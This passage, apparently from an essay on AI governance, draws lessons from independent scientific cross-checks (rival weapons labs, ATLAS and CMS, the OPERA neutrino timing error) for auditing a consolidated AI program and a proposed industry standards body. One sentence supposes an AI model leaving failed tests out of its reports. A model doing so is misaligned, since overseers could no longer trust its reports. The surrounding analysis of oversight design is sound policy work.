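Separate teams are expensive. Mello (2014), a longtime critic of the laboratories, told a government commission that Los Alamos and Livermore were largely redundant, and that peer review didn't justify so much duplication. The committee thought the benefits of independent teams probably outweighed the costs, but it didn't estimate how many errors a cheaper arrangement would miss.

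### Two detectors at one accelerator

CERN, a European physics laboratory, operates the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva that smashes protons together. Two teams of about 3,000 scientists each, ATLAS and CMS, built detectors at different points on its ring. Both wanted to find the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted in 1964.

The ATLAS and CMS detectors can study the same particles but work differently. ATLAS uses liquid argon to measure the energy of light particles such as electrons, while CMS uses crystals. Their magnets are also designed differently. Because of these differences, a mistake in one detector would be unlikely to appear in the same form in the other.

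On July 4, 2012, both teams announced a new particle with a mass of about 125 to 126 gigaelectronvolts. Each had a signal about five standard deviations above what it would expect without the particle. Chance alone would produce a signal that strong about once in 3.5 million attempts. The second result was valuable mainly because it made a fault in one detector or analysis a much less likely explanation.

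Agreement between the two teams can also mislead. In December 2015 both reported hints of another particle, about six times as heavy as the Higgs boson, and both warned that the evidence was too weak to claim a discovery. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it, but the signal disappeared when the teams collected more data in 2016. Both teams had seen random fluctuations in roughly the same place, not the effect of a fault shared by their detectors.

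ATLAS and CMS each elect their own leaders. Most of their members work for universities and institutes in dozens of countries, which also provide most of the money, so CERN's managers can't end a critic's career by dismissing him. But the teams use the same accelerator, some of the same simulation software and many of the same theoretical predictions. If a prediction of how often ordinary collisions look like ones that produced a Higgs boson were wrong, both teams could make the same mistake.

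### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011 a team called OPERA reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had traveled faster than light. CERN had sent them 730 kilometers through the Earth to OPERA's detector at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. They seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. If correct, the result would have contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity.

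The OPERA team had used about 16,000 neutrinos and spent months looking for a mistake. The measured speed was six standard deviations from the speed of light, so chance was not a plausible explanation. Some members still refused to sign the paper. When the team announced the result, it asked other physicists to examine it.

The team might have misjudged when the neutrinos left, because CERN produced them in long pulses. OPERA repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses, and twenty neutrinos arrived about 62 nanoseconds early, almost exactly as before. This ruled out an error in how the team had treated the pulses, but the new test used the same timing equipment in Italy and so repeated any fault there.

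In February 2012 OPERA announced that it had found a badly connected fiber-optic cable and a clock that ran slightly too fast. The cable made the neutrinos seem about 73 nanoseconds early, and the clock error partly canceled this out. To find out how long the cable had been loose, OPERA worked with LVD, another experiment in the same underground laboratory. Some particles from space pass through both detectors, so the two teams could compare the times they had recorded over several years. They found that OPERA's times had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in 2008 and stayed wrong until the end of 2011.

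In March a third experiment at Gran Sasso, ICARUS, reported that the seven neutrinos it had timed traveled at the speed of light. In May, CERN sent more short pulses, and all four Gran Sasso experiments that measured them, including OPERA, found no sign of anything faster than light.

Correcting the error took nine months. Physicists needed detectors with separate electronics and people who would gain from showing that OPERA was wrong, but they didn't need a second accelerator. The case also shows how little a repeated test can add, since twenty more neutrinos timed through the same loose cable were less useful than seven timed with another team's equipment.

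OPERA's error was easier to correct than many AI faults would be. The result contradicted a well-tested theory, so almost everyone suspected a mistake. If the same cable had shifted a less surprising measurement by 60 nanoseconds, people might have accepted the result. An AI model that leaves failed tests out of its reports produces results that look better than expected but still plausible.

### What the checkers had of their own

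In all three cases, the checkers had their own leaders and equipment, and they could advance their careers without pleasing the team they checked. They also had a way to make their findings known. At the weapons laboratories, reporting findings is partly a legal duty, while physicists publish their results and compete for credit.

| Teams | What they kept separate | What they shared |
|---|---|---|
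| Los Alamos and Livermore | Directors, staff, simulation software, models of plutonium | Funding agency, old test data, military requirements |
| ATLAS and CMS | Leaders, detectors, data analysis, most funding | Accelerator, theoretical predictions, some software |
| OPERA and the other Gran Sasso experiments | Teams, detectors, much of the electronics | Neutrino beam, measured distance from CERN, part of the timing system |

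The teams had little protection against errors in what they shared. If surveyors had overestimated the distance from CERN to Gran Sasso by 18 meters, neutrinos would have appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early in every experiment there.

Teams in a consolidated AI program would probably share training data, graders, simulated workplaces for testing, and a safety theory. Two teams with separate managers but the same grader would be like OPERA repeating its measurement with the same cable. Like CERN, the program could share its most expensive equipment, in this case data centers, and pay for two versions of far cheaper parts, such as graders, where a hidden error would do the most damage.

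### An international project with one builder or several

Some proposals for a consolidated program already allow for such arrangements. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project led by the US and governed jointly with other democratic countries. The founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced models for AI research outside the project.

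The author describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option, whereas Forethought guessed in an earlier note that a single Western project would be bad on balance. The new proposal is meant to address the earlier worry about power by giving other governments a say. He still worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power, especially when he compares the project with well-regulated private companies.

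The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founding members. Half of the computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founding members, so that no country could use them alone.

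These measures protect mainly against one country seizing the project. They would do less to uncover unknown faults, since a government with a kill switch still needs a reason to use it. The draft treaty requires extensive testing, but it covers votes in much more detail than who would do the tests.

The project would hire one or more existing companies to build its AI. If it hired two, they could work like Los Alamos and Livermore, using different training methods and examining each other's models as a duty. Each could report serious findings to all the founding governments at once, so that no single government could suppress them. However, the members would vote on the values the AI should have, and both companies would have to follow the result. A mistake in those instructions could appear in both models, just as separate teams of programmers made similar mistakes when they worked from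 one specification.

Two builders would also mean two chances of a dangerous system, unless the second did checking instead of training equally powerful models. The draft's list of major decisions includes the choice of company but not the budget for checking, so the US could cut that budget with its own votes alone unless the treaty protected it.

### A standards body run by the companies

The leading American companies are planning a looser arrangement, a joint standards body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing it before Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly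 advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In late September the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They hadn't explained how it would enforce its standards.

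Their model is FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. But FINRA gets much of its power from the government. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join, and a federal agency oversees its rules. According to Stan, the AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. A company that dislikes the new body's standards might therefore leave or never join.

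American nuclear power companies do something closer to cross-checks. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspection teams include employees from other companies' plants. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. The institute keeps its reports confidential, which encourages frankness, and the federal regulator can still shut down a plant that ignores a serious problem. The AI body's reported functions don't include inspections by rivals, although it could add them.

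Common standards could improve each developer's tests but make developers' errors more alike, because everyone would run the same tests. Suppose the standards reduce each developer's miss rate from 20% to 15% but raise the correlation between two developers' errors from 0.4 to 0.7. If the developers check each other fully, the share of faults that both miss rises slightly, from 10.4% to 11.2%. With the limited access, reporting and repair assumed earlier, the share of faults left in a system falls from 17.3% to 13.9%. The standards would therefore help while developers seldom check each other, but could do harm if those checks became thorough.

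The body could avoid much of this trade-off by setting standards for what companies disclose rather than how they look for faults. It might require every company to report incidents within three days and give auditors the same access as employees, but let the auditors design their own tests. ATLAS and CMS agreed on common statistical methods so that they could combine their results, but kept their detectors different.

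### Whether an internal check can last

The main objection to separate teams inside one program is that whoever creates them can abolish them. The close examination of the W76 warhead by two teams ended because people found it cumbersome. In the 1990s, Sandia relied on the independence of its California and New Mexico sites to get useful reviews, but it has since spread its weapons work across both. Neither decision required bad intent. A check that rarely finds a major fault looks like a waste of money, even if it is the reason faults are rare.

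A leader with something to hide would have a stronger reason to close it. A consolidated program would also leave fewer outsiders with the skill to recognize and expose wrongdoing, as Forethought warned in an earlier note.

The nuclear laboratories have reduced this problem but not eliminated it. A group of retired weapons experts advises the military on the state of the arsenal each year, and Britain's weapons establishment provides reviewers who work for another government. Retired AI researchers would fall out of date much faster than retired bomb designers, so an AI program would need to keep replacing its retired reviewers. Foreign reviewers would be useful only if their own country still had people who could train advanced models.

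Livermore has lasted more than 70 years, partly because it had supporters that its funding agency didn't control. The Air Force helped create it, the Navy chose it to design the warhead for the Polaris missile, and members of Congress favored competition. In 1995 a government advisory group recommended moving much of Livermore's weapons work elsewhere, but President Clinton kept all three nuclear weapons laboratories. An AI program's second team would be harder to abolish if a law guaranteed its budget and it reported to a legislature or several governments. Lawmakers could still change that law, and they may do so most readily during a crisis.

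Competition between companies isn't permanent either. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, after nine years of keeping them separate. Rivals can also refuse to help each other, as when OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned their mutual testing agreement. Or they can collude, as Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler did when they used technical meetings to agree not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for this in 2021. AI companies could similarly use a standards body to agree that nobody needs to do more than the minimum.

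Daimler escaped a fine because it had told the Commission about the agreement. A company can gain by exposing its partners, but a team inside a consolidated program could escape punishment this way only if the law allowed it. Competition authorities can block a merger between two leading AI companies, while the head of a program might be able to merge two of its teams with just a memo.
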